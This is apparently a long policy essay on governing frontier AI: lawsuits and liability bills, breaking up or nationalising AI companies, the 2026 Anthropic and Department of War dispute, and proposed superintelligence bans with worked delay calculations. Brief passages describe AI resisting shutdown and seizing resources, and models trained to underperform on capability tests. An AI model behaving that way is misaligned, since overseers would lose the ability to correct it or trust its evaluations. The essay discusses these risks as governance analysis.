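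The companies could also argue that a state judge should not decide a question of national security and competition with China, though they have no federal AI statute to cite. They may still try to move the case to federal court, as OpenAI did with a lawsuit by Florida. Florida called OpenAI's arguments for the move "frivolous" and "preposterous", according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026).

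Judges are also reluctant to supervise an industry. California courts can decline an unfair competition claim that would require them to settle complex economic policy or oversee a business for years. The proposed order would be hard to supervise because "more capable" has no agreed measure. A new model might be better at chemistry and worse at programming, and a repair that made an old model more reliable might count as an increase in capability. The court would need its own evaluators. It would also have to decide whether stopping these five companies would make anyone safer if others, including the Chinese developers, continued.

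The groups reasonably reply that courts have restrained dangerous industries before. In 1907 the Supreme Court sided with Georgia against copper smelters whose fumes were drifting over the border from Tennessee. When states tried to use nuisance law against power companies' greenhouse gases, the court refused in 2011 because Congress had already given the job of regulating them to the Environmental Protection Agency. Nobody has the equivalent job for frontier AI. But the smelter fumes were already killing Georgia's forests, while most of the harm in the new case is still a forecast. A judge who takes the danger seriously seems more likely to order something narrow, such as independent monitoring of agent tests, than to freeze all frontier AI development.

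### Harm to identified people

Courts have an easier task when a claimant can name the victim and the product. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, in separate but coordinated cases. Their main charge is that the company claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The alleged harms include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and assisting with suicide. On the same day, lawyers for individuals filed four more suits in San Francisco, after about a dozen earlier ones. A judge can read the conversation, compare it with what the company promised and hear from doctors about the injury. The company can still dispute causation, but nobody has to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened.

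The states are using these familiar claims to seek penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, Claims Journal reported. Florida, which first sued in June, asked a judge on 28 September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. Its motion used Altman's calls for regulation against him: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast" (quoted in Stan 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The motion was still pending in mid-November. Even if the states win, evidence that a chatbot hurt a teenager supports an order about chatbots and teenagers much better than one about self-improving AI.

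### Bills to widen or narrow liability

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to settle whether AI counts as a product. It would let people sue developers in federal court for defective designs and inadequate warnings. By contrast, the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed three months earlier, would protect a developer from lawsuits over mistakes that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make with its AI, as long as the developer published specified technical information. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

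The European Union has gone further with revised product liability rules that cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, which helps claimants who cannot inspect a model. But only individuals can claim, so the rules would not help a company in Hugging Face's position.

Lummis's bill would create a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. The Illinois bill that would shield developers with published safety protocols is much broader, because it covers critical harms. The industry's case for such protection has some merit. A developer cannot foresee everything that customers will do with a general-purpose model, and a jury that has just heard about a death may think any missing precaution was obvious. A small company may not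 survive even a lawsuit it would win. Protection from liability also gives companies a reason to meet a clear standard, whereas the threat of unpredictable damages may only lead them to hire more lawyers.

The effect of the protection depends on what a company has to do to earn it. Under the Illinois bill, a developer could write and publish its own protocol, then cause a disaster through ordinary negligence without paying the victims. It would have no financial reason to take more than the minimum precautions. A legislature could require an outside audit against a public standard and withdraw the protection from companies that hide incidents. It could also protect companies only from punitive damages, so that victims would still be compensated, but that would remove the payments that Weil hopes will motivate companies to prevent a catastrophe.

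## Changing who owns and controls the companies

Some critics think licences, audits and lawsuits disappoint because they leave the same people in charge. A few companies have most of the computing power, data, money and political access. They can influence laws as legislators write them and easily afford the penalties for breaking them. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's effects on society, argued in its *2025 Landscape Report* that nobody can hold the industry accountable without confronting the power of firms such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, adds that companies present themselves as defenders of civilisation so that any demand for accountability looks like a threat to the nation.

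California's disclosure law fits this view because it required the leading companies to do little that was new, but the order that took Anthropic's models offline in June does not fit it, because the government chose to overrule a rich company and did so within hours.

### How chips, clouds and models connect

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models. Cloud companies buy the chips and rent time on them to most developers. Google designs chips, runs a cloud business and trains Gemini. Many suppliers also own part of the developers they supply.

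| Supplier | Developer | Investment | Computing deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | Roughly 27% of the shares in October 2025 | OpenAI committed $250 billion to Microsoft's cloud |
| Amazon | Anthropic | $8 billion by November 2024 | Amazon became Anthropic's main training partner |
| Google | Anthropic | About 14% in early 2025, without votes | Up to a million Google chips, agreed in October 2025 |
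| Microsoft and Nvidia | Anthropic | Up to $5 billion and $10 billion, agreed in November 2025 | Anthropic committed $30 billion to Microsoft's cloud |

Later share sales will have changed the percentages, and Anthropic has since signed much larger computing contracts. In the last deal, Nvidia invests in Anthropic, which pays Microsoft, which buys chips from Nvidia, so some of the money returns to Nvidia. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied the first three partnerships in 2025 and found that the cloud companies had gained some rights to be consulted or to control decisions, and that the developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud.

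These ties matter for safety because a cloud company could refuse to provide computing for a reckless training run, but it would then lose sales and the value of its shares.

American officials measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding the results. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, a total above 1,800 means that a market is highly concentrated. Synergy Research, a market analyst, put Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 29%, 20% and 13% of the world's cloud business in late 2025:

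29² + 20² + 13² = 1,410

The many smaller firms add little to the score, so the cloud market is below the threshold. A chip designer with 80% of its market would score 6,400 on its own. A company's lawyers will therefore argue for a broad definition of the market, and its critics for a narrow one.

### Breaking companies up

The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have proposed separating the layers of the industry, so that a company could not both rent out computing power and train models on it. AI Now's Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West raised the same idea in 2023. Under this rule, Google would have to sell either its cloud or its model business, and Microsoft might have to give up its stake in OpenAI.

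A court can order this only if a company has broken antitrust law. It is legal to be large, or to win a monopoly with a better product. The government has to prove that the company gained or kept its monopoly by illegitimate means, then persuade a judge that nothing milder will work. The break-up of the telephone company AT&T took effect in 1984, ten years after the Justice Department sued. After winning its case over Google's search monopoly, the department wanted Google to sell its stake in Anthropic, but it dropped the demand in March 2025. The judge later refused to make Google sell even its web browser. Congress could act faster by banning the combination, as it did in 1933 with ordinary banking and most investment banking.

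The usual objection to break-ups is that they create more racers, which raised the risk in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model. Whether they do depends on which parts of a company are separated. Splitting OpenAI into two developers would add a racer, but separating Google's cloud business from its model business would not, at least at first. That separation could still encourage racing indirectly, because a cloud company with no model of its own would look for more developers to supply. Google's AI researchers would also lose the advertising and cloud profits that now support them, and might have to release models sooner to raise money.

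### Blocking investments and mergers

Stopping companies from combining is easier than separating them later. US law forbids a purchase that may substantially lessen competition, so officials do not have to prove past misconduct. In 2021, the FTC sued to stop Nvidia from buying the chip designer Arm, and Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later. Max von Thun and Daniel Hanley of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, want regulators to apply similar scrutiny to AI partnerships.

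Partnerships are harder for regulators to review than takeovers. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models, without buying the company. British regulators decided in 2025 that they could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI because Microsoft influenced OpenAI but did not control it.

A strict merger policy could also stop a merger that made people safer. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that rival and help it. If two leading developers tried to join forces in this way, an antitrust official would see a textbook case for intervention.

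### Treating computing power as a utility

Narechania and Sitaraman would also apply some of the rules for railways and electricity companies to AI. A cloud company would have to serve all customers on fair terms, perhaps at prices a regulator approved. It could not withhold machines from a rival or give its own researchers the best ones. Congress would probably have to pass a new law, because in January 2025 an appeals court stopped the Federal Communications Commission from using an existing law to impose similar duties on internet providers.

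A duty to serve everyone is dangerous if it includes careless developers and criminals. The law could make service conditional on a safety licence, much as a railway must carry goods but can set rules for explosives. Cloud companies would then have a legal reason to find out what their largest customers were training. But whoever controlled the conditions would gain great power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that central control over computing could help rulers suppress dissent, and that remote "kill switches" could give attackers a new target.

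### Public developers, from one country or several

Sitaraman and Alex Pascal, a former White House official, have argued for a publicly owned AI developer to work alongside private ones. Congress could create and fund one by law, as it did in 1933 with the Tennessee Valley Authority, which still sells electricity. Officials would no longer depend entirely on private companies for models or expertise, and public researchers could study safety without having to sell anything.

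Switzerland shows what a modest version looks like. In 2025 its public universities and supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters, which they trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb for training compute,

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

This is about a twentieth of the 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in the earlier example. A public developer of this size adds little to the race, but it also gives the public little control over frontier AI development. One large enough to keep up with Anthropic and OpenAI would be another competitor in the race.

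An international laboratory could avoid that problem if it replaced the private projects. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Governments would have to sign a treaty and ban such work outside the consortium in their own countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a narrower partnership between companies and the United States and its allies. The partnership would probably be less secure than a purely national project but harder to misuse, because several governments would share the decisions. China would be outside it, so the race between states could continue.

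### Nationalisation

In October 2026, the national-security journalist Spencer Ackerman called for full public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. He compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control.

The president could not seize the companies without Congress. When President Truman took over the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires fair payment for property the government takes, and OpenAI alone was worth $500 billion at the price investors paid in October 2025. The government would get the computers, model weights and contracts, but it could not stop the researchers from leaving together, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do after the board fired Sam Altman in 2023.

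A government may not need to formally nationalise AI companies to take control of frontier development. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how it could take so much of the available computing power that private companies could no longer do frontier training runs. The paper warns that a centralised project without enough caution and security could do more damage than the present arrangement.

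A cheaper option is for the government to own some of the shares. Euronews' *Public ownership of AI?* (2026) reported in June that American officials were considering a stake in the industry. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defended government stakes in major companies for their "civic dividends". Such stakes would change who gets the profits much more than who makes the decisions. When the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. At Meta, the government could not outvote Zuckerberg even with a 30% stake. It would also lose money on its shares whenever it slowed a company down.

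| Proposal | Danger it could reduce | Danger it could increase |
|---|---|---|
| Separating clouds from model developers | Concentration of power | Loss of control, if new developers join the race |
| Blocking mergers and investments | Concentration of power | Loss of control, if careful developers cannot combine |
| Computing as a utility | Private concentration of power, and misuse if suppliers check their customers | Misuse if suppliers have to serve anyone, and state power if officials control access |
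| A public developer | Dependence on a few private owners | Loss of control, if it competes at the frontier |
| An exclusive international laboratory | Loss of control through racing | Concentration of power, and misuse if thieves copy the weights |
| Nationalisation | Loss of control through commercial racing | Concentration of power, and racing between states |

Either approach can be combined with other measures. Extra competitors are much less dangerous under a limit on training that binds them all, because they can then compete on price and usefulness without trying to build the most capable system first. If loss of control is the main worry, I think such a limit should come before any breakup. Nationalisation has a harder problem, because a government that owned the technology would also control the police, the army and the agencies meant to supervise it.

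### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War is the best available evidence about how the state might use that control. Most of the dates below come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out largely undisputed facts.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
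| Autumn 2025 | The department asks Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gives up most of its restrictions but keeps two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. |
| 24 February 2026 | Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept. |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses. |
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with the company. |
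| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a "supply chain risk". |
| 27 August | Lin rules that the government acted illegally. |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds a separate designation, made under a different law. |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case. |

The government's main argument is a democratic one, that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. The department also worried, on practical grounds, that a supplier with strong opinions might change its product. Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, so it could make a later one refuse a task in the middle of a war. Officials cited an Anthropic executive who had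 questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) agreed that the department makes military decisions and is free to choose another supplier. But he argued that current models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He pointed out that officials had threatened both to label Anthropic a security risk and to force it to supply Claude as essential to national security.

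Lin found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the department was running it, and could not see what the department asked it to do. The day after the formal designation, a senior official was still emailing Amodei about a contract, saying they were "very close". Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a "public example" of a critic, and that doing so violated the company's right to free speech.

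The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). That case involved a 2018 law that defines supply chain risk more broadly than the one Lin applied. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that the company could not reach into deployed models, but said the military could not use AI that stayed "trapped in amber". It also held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson objected that Congress had meant the law for deliberate subversion, not for a contractor's "honest and upfront" restrictions.

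Morse (2026) thought in November that the full D.C. Circuit would probably rehear Anthropic's case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

The government is right that a chief executive's conscience is a poor substitute for law. Many people who admire Amodei's two restrictions would object if another company refused to help defend an ally. Congress could settle both issues by passing laws on surveillance and autonomous weapons. But besides insisting on democratic control of its own weapons, the government tried to cut Amodei's company off from customers that had nothing to do with the military. The only written justification Lin found in the record was a four-page memorandum.

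Private ownership gave Anthropic the means to resist. The company could refuse publicly, sue and keep operating on its other income. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in its support. In a nationalised laboratory, an official would probably have replaced whoever objected. But the protection was still weak, because one company's refusal does little to restrain a government if its competitors will take the work. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the ban.

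The dispute is strong evidence about the danger of concentrated power. It is much weaker evidence about loss of control, because the two sides disagreed about who may give Claude orders, and neither claimed that Claude had stopped obeying them.

### The case for private ownership

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, writes in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* that people have called for sweeping political control in every major technological revolution. Several private companies can try different approaches, so they need not all make the same mistake, and dissatisfied customers can switch to a rival. Companies also have the engineers, whom a government would struggle to recruit at civil-service salaries.

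Even under dispersed ownership, a small group controls the leading AI models. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counts five companies that control them, and at Meta and Google a few founders can outvote everyone else. Customers do not protect people outside the market, such as the staff of Hugging Face. But control split among five owners who distrust one another is still harder to misuse than control held by one, and the five remain subject to a government that does not profit directly from their success.

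A stronger argument against government ownership is that people harmed by AI could find it harder to sue. The federal government is immune from many lawsuits over its own policy decisions, and the law that lets people sue it for negligence does not allow punitive damages. Nearly 1,200 people in Nevada, Utah and Arizona sued after the government's nuclear tests exposed them to fallout. In 1987 an appeals court ruled that the government was immune because how it conducted the tests was a matter of policy. Congress agreed to compensate victims in 1990, decades after the explosions. A family harmed by a private AI company could at least have a court consider whether the company had been careless.

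The nuclear programme also shows how hard it is for an owner to regulate itself. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split the agency in 1974, after critics had complained for years that it put promotion ahead of safety. A government-owned AI developer would need a separate regulator from the start, with the power to stop a training run and leaders whom the president could not easily dismiss.

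## Pausing or banning superintelligence development

Changing who owns AI companies, licensing them or suing them would still let somebody build superintelligence. People who think nobody could control such a system, whether a company or a government owned it, want the law to ban everyone from building it, at least until someone can show how to build it safely.

### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

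On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose the pause if the companies did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. No company paused in response. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, and complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

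By 2025 campaigners were asking for much more than a delay. That September Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI alignment, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They called for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that their proposed treaty has no end date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They suggest first creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help with the transition.

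In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Bengio and Wozniak signed again, joined by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 people signed in total. No government has enacted such a ban.

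British and American legislators introduced bills to ban superintelligence in September 2026, after the summer's break-ins. The British MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill, a kind that seldom becomes law without the government's support. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that several employees of AI companies had endorsed the American bill. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said an "existential catastrophe" was the most likely result of the present path.

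Sanders has a second bill, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, that would halt construction of new AI data centres. It had little support in Congress in July (Siegel and Portuondo, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, 2026). On 17 November, two weeks after Democrats won both chambers, a group of current and newly elected representatives urged Congress to pass it (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Much of the support has little to do with superintelligence. For example, Food & Water Watch's campaign page, *Congress: No New Data Centers!*, focuses on electricity bills, water and the climate.

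### The case for stopping

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that because alignment is unsolved, a system can behave well in training and still have the wrong goal. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would have reason to take resources that people need and to stop them from switching it off. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it.

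Each step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is plausible, but together the steps do not justify near-certainty that superintelligence would cause human extinction. People can still support a ban if they think extinction is much less likely, since few would accept even a 5% chance of it in exchange for better AI products.

The promised benefits of superintelligence include medical cures, but Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody can enjoy a cure after being killed by the system that found it. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to their book, they describe a ban that would allow existing chatbots and self-driving cars, as well as medical AI that had proper oversight and was not dangerously general. They are not hostile to technology in general. They think the US Food and Drug Administration kills more people by delaying drugs than it saves, and they suggest building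 more nuclear power stations to make up for some of the progress lost to the ban.

Andrea Miotti leads ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban. Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should not wait for another warning shot. Miotti's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, would also outlaw some steps towards superintelligence, such as AI that improves AI and systems that can escape their controls, so a developer would break the law well before finishing a superintelligence.

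PauseAI, a protest group, wants an international pause on training the most capable general models until developers can show that they know how to build them safely. It mainly argues that developers should bear the burden of proof, as they would under a training licence.

### What a ban has to specify

A ban on superintelligence needs a definition of what it forbids and a measurable proxy for it. Similarly, a law against dangerous driving needs a speed limit, because the police can measure speed more easily than danger. The ban also needs an enforcer, penalties and a condition for lifting it.

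Sanders and Casar's bill would ban any AI system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would also ban any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Most definitions of superintelligence require a system to beat the best humans at nearly everything, but this one does not specify which humans or how many tasks. A prosecutor could argue that the best models of 2026 already qualify, while a company could argue that no model does until it can do every ordinary office job.

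The summary doesn't specify an amount of compute or a test score. A new cabinet department would do the measuring, monitor frontier models at every stage, and oversee the removal of abilities such as evading shutdown. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it would be too late to act once a superintelligence existed, so the ban depends on detecting a project before it builds one.

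The penalties are severe enough to matter to a rich company. A firm that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means dissolving the company, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, and the definition is open to that challenge.

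The ban would be permanent. A separate pause on other advanced AI would last until the new department had rules and a process for reviewing models. That could take a while. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, opened a year after Congress created it in 2010. An administration hostile to AI could prolong the pause by never finishing the rules, and a friendly one could end it early by quickly issuing weak rules.

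The October 2025 statement would keep its ban in place until there is broad scientific consensus, but scientists who disagree about the danger today may never reach one, and the statement does not say who would judge whether they had. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, sets clearer conditions. A pause starts when a model fails a test for a dangerous ability and ends when the problem has been dealt with. However, a danger that the tests miss would not trigger a pause.

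### Four places to draw the line

| Limit on | How a developer could get round it | Harmless work it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Use better methods, or divide the work among several models | A very large model for weather or biology |
| Tested abilities | Train the model to do badly on the tests | A model that finds software flaws so that engineers can fix them |
| Automated AI research | Have an engineer approve the AI's work and call it human research | Routine code that makes chips run more efficiently |
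| Data-centre construction | Use existing centres, or build abroad | Computing for hospitals and ordinary businesses |

A compute limit is the only one of the four that can stop a particular training run before it starts, but it weakens with time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, after about 27 months a limit of 10²⁶ operations would allow a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁷ today. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would affect more universities and small companies.

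This is why Yudkowsky and Soares also want to stop research into better algorithms. They suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring. At a realistic speed, eight such chips would need about 1,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the limit leaves a wide margin for better algorithms. But many university laboratories own more than eight, and a ban on publishing algorithms would face a free-speech challenge in the United States.

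A limit on abilities targets the danger more directly, but testers can apply it only to a model that already exists. It also requires tests precise enough to show when a model is safe. Bostrom's model of safety testing assumes that tests can usually identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk of catastrophe from a 20% risk. If real tests are like that, it is much easier to use them to justify starting a pause than ending one.

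The limits on automated research have become more specific. In November, Amodei proposed requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait as an experiment. The companies' earlier promises on pacing had lacked numerical limits of this kind. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026).

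| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are middle estimates from a model with wide uncertainty. Lifland generously assumed that the longer period would begin in January 2027 and apply to every improvement. In practice, a company could divide a large improvement into several small ones and argue that none was significant. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research, leaving the rest free to serve customers. Inspectors would then have to tell research from customer service, and companies would have a strong incentive to mislabel research.

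Data centres are the easiest of the four to see, because a building that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. But a moratorium on new ones would not stop a company from training a superintelligence in the centres it already has. It would also raise the value of those centres, which mostly belong to the largest companies. The moratorium would end when Congress passed a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". If Congress wanted construction to resume, it could pass a weak law and declare the condition met.

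A workable ban would probably need at least two of these limits. A compute limit that falls over time could stop most dangerous training runs before they began, and a limit on automated research would slow the discovery of methods that get around the compute limit.

### What a year's delay costs

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most diseases and even ageing. A ban that lasted too long would therefore also cause deaths, although nobody could identify the people who died because of it.

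Counting only people now alive, a delay saves more lives than it costs when

cut in the chance of extinction > lives lost to the delay / world population

Suppose a year's delay costs 20 million lives that AI would have saved, which is about a third of all deaths in a year. With 8.2 billion people alive,

20 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.24%

The year's delay is worthwhile only if the safety work done in that time cuts the chance of human extinction by more than 0.24 percentage points. A reduction from 10% to 9.7% would be enough.

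| What a year's delay costs | Break-even cut in the chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 million lives | 0.01 percentage points |
| 20 million lives | 0.24 percentage points |
| 62 million lives, or every death in a year | 0.76 percentage points |

Whether a year of work can reduce the risk enough to offset the deaths caused by the delay depends on how large the risk is. At a 10% risk, researchers would have to remove about a fortieth of it. At a 0.2% risk, the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented even if they removed all of it.

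Starting a year late pushes back every later cure by a year, so slow clinical trials would not reduce the number of deaths caused by the delay. Medical exemptions would reduce it if narrower AI can find many of the same cures. The calculation also depends on how long the people saved would live, and most people who die in a given year are old. If the cures gave each of the 20 million another ten years, while extinction took an average of 40 years from everyone, the break-even cut in extinction risk would fall to 0.06 percentage points.

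Bostrom assumes that the cures would do far more than that. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence gave them the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds for good. If the only choice were between launching it now and never, and x were the chance that it killed everyone, launching would lengthen the average life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

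Few people propose never building it, so the more useful question is how long to wait. Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m + r) / (m − n)]

where p is the chance of extinction if the launch happens today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m before superintelligence and n afterwards. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results, among others:

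| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

When safety progress is very slow, an early launch is usually better because waiting gains little. The wait is also shorter when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done.

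Bostrom's preference for short delays depends heavily on a simplified death rate. He turns 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. In a population of 8.2 billion, that would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. This overstates the harm of short delays. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, using the real rate of 0.76% lengthens the best delay from eight months to about 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

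The best launch date also depends on other assumptions. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years. With a 50% risk and no safety progress, the same change makes it best never to launch, rather than to launch now. Assuming a much better quality of life after superintelligence favors launching earlier. Bostrom also notes that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to hurry than people who are young and comfortable, so no single date is best for everyone.

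Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom extinction would prevent from ever existing. Including them usually favours more caution, but not always a long delay. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, though any such estimate is very speculative. Waiting also leaves people exposed to other dangers that a superintelligence might remove, such as engineered diseases. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concluded that delay tends to reduce the total risk only if the danger from AI is high compared with all the others.

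In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom warns that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. He favours moving quickly until researchers have a system capable enough to matter, then pausing for months or a few years to study it before wide use.

### What could go wrong with a pause

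Critics of a pause worry that AI could improve suddenly when it ends. Suppose that the computing available to a company doubles every year during a three-year pause, while better methods halve the compute that a model needs. When training resumes, the company could take a step equivalent to

2³ × 2³ = 64

times the compute of its last model. Without the pause, it would have taken several smaller steps and could have noticed problems along the way.

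Regulators could reduce this danger by lifting the limit gradually. If they doubled it every three months, counting improvements in methods, the 64-fold increase would take 18 months. Companies would also buy fewer chips if they could not use them for training. The data-centre moratorium would more directly slow the build-up of computing during the pause. But lifting the limit gradually works only if the regulator keeps its powers after the pause officially ends, when the companies would be pressing hardest to remove them.

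A pause could also move the work to less careful developers. Bostrom thinks a pause would have the fewest side effects if a leading company used up its own lead on extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. Such a lead is currently only a few months. A government could order a longer pause, but if it exempted national security, the work might move into secret military projects. An international ban would leave developers fewer places to go, if inspectors could enforce it. Supporters reply that frontier training needs scarce chips and enormous buildings, so most developers could not continue elsewhere. This is a good argument about private companies, but a weaker one about a large state that already has the chips.

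Enforcing a ban could itself become dangerous. Nora Belrose's 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a worldwide ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Supporters answer that governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without controlling everyone's lives, and that a ban would affect only a small number of very large data centres. That is true today, but AI systems are quickly becoming easier to build, unlike enriched uranium. If methods kept improving until someone could build a dangerous system on home computers, inspectors would have to watch ordinary people or let the ban fail. The risk of abuse therefore grows the longer a ban lasts, unless the ban also stops research into better methods, and stopping that research would require intrusive powers too.

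A temporary ban can also become permanent if the people in charge keep postponing its end. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Lawmakers could set an expiry date and require a new vote to extend the ban, but it might then lapse when it was most needed.

### Amodei's position and his critics

Amodei thinks a slowdown is worth having only if researchers can learn from the extra time, so he dismisses the 2023 pause but now supports pacing. He wrote that safety research on the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas current models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He still opposes stopping because he worries about authoritarian states, thinks the benefits are too great to give up, and believes developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

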